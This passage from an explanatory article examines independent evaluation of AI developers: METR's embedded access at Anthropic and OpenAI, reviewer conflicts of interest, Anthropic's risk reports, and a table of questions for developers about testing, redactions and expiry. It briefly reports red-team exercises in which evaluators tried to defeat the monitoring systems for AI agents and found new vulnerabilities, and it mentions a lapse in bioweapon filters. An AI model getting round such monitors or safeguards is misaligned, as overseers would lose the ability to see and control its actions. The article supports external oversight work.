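Outside reviews also take time. METR published its verdict on the July models 113 days after the August report's cut-off date. By then, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training two more models. An evaluator already working inside the company could learn of a jump in capability at the same time as the staff.

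In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading developers to admit independent evaluators. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR employees "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. McCandlish said METR's study of the company's pace was separate from this arrangement and had begun well before it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported giving independent evaluators the same access as employees.

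METR has also done shorter placements at both companies. In March it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In October it reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with one person from METR and one from Redwood Research. The evaluators found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. Evaluators can demonstrate weaknesses like these directly, but to judge the pace of research they have to interpret many uncertain figures.

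Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but Mother Jones considers the current arrangement far from the independence standards that examiners must meet. METR has access because company policy allows it, and a reviewer that needs the company's cooperation for its next project has a reason to avoid conflict. During the study of Anthropic, the company offered a job to one of the report's co-authors, who declined. METR has since changed its rules to require anyone who receives such an offer to step aside.

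METR does not take payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models for its research. It relies on donations, and by August it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. None of its employees held shares in Anthropic at the time of the report, but METR acknowledged in May that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

Some of these pressures work against the company. METR also belongs to a small community that is very worried about catastrophic AI risk, and some of its members may be quicker to believe alarming evidence. Readers should give more weight to findings that go against a reviewer's likely bias, and look for reviewers with different biases.

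Anthropic's own rules do not guarantee an independent review of its Risk Reports. The company promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive external review, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to govern Anthropic, can request a review, but it had not done so for the August report when thezvi reviewed it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic did include a review by Claude of its assessment of misaligned models. Claude may spot mistakes in the argument, but it can't independently assure readers that Claude models are trustworthy.

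### What to ask the developer

A reader can put the following questions to any developer, even without METR's access.

| Question | A bad answer | A useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which version did you test? | "Our latest model" | The exact version and test dates, and whether staff now use a stronger one |
| With what harness and how much effort? | "Our standard settings" | The tools, number of attempts and computing budget, and whether scores were still rising at the end |
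| What would have counted as failure? | "We considered the evidence as a whole" | A result that the company wrote down before testing, and what it would have done |
| Which claims rest on surveys? | "Our researchers agree it can't do this" | The exact questions, possible answers, number of replies and any answers that changed |
| What did you redact? | "Some sensitive details" | The subject of each cut, which conclusions depend on it and who has seen the full text |
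| When does the assessment expire? | "We will update it as needed" | A date, the events that would end it sooner and the restrictions that would then apply |

Readers should first check an assessment's version and expiry date, because a careful assessment of the wrong model is of little use. Someone who opened Anthropic's August report in November would have read about Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. To make a decision about Anthropic's current risk, they would also have needed to ask about the newer Models 3 and 4.

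The question about failure is the hardest to answer after the fact. In the February survey, five of 16 employees at first gave answers that pointed to danger, and Anthropic kept its conclusion after speaking to them. If the company had decided beforehand how many such answers would require more testing, readers could have seen whether it followed its own rule. Readers can also check whether a report's stated limitations affect its conclusions. thezvi complains that in the August report Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions.

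A reviewer can get good answers to all six questions and still miss a safeguard that isn't working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in filtering that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. According to the rud.is commentary, Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and after disclosing it in August, raised its past estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A reviewer who checked only the written argument could easily have missed the gap. Readers should therefore ask when someone last confirmed, from operating records, that each safeguard was running for every group of users.

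A bad answer means the reader can't rely on that part of the assessment, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous. A board member can then ask to see the unredacted report and commission a second review before approving wider use. A regulator with the necessary powers can keep temporary restrictions in place until the company answers. An outside reader can only look for independent evidence, as METR did with Opus 4.6, and should suspend judgement if nobody outside the company has used the model.
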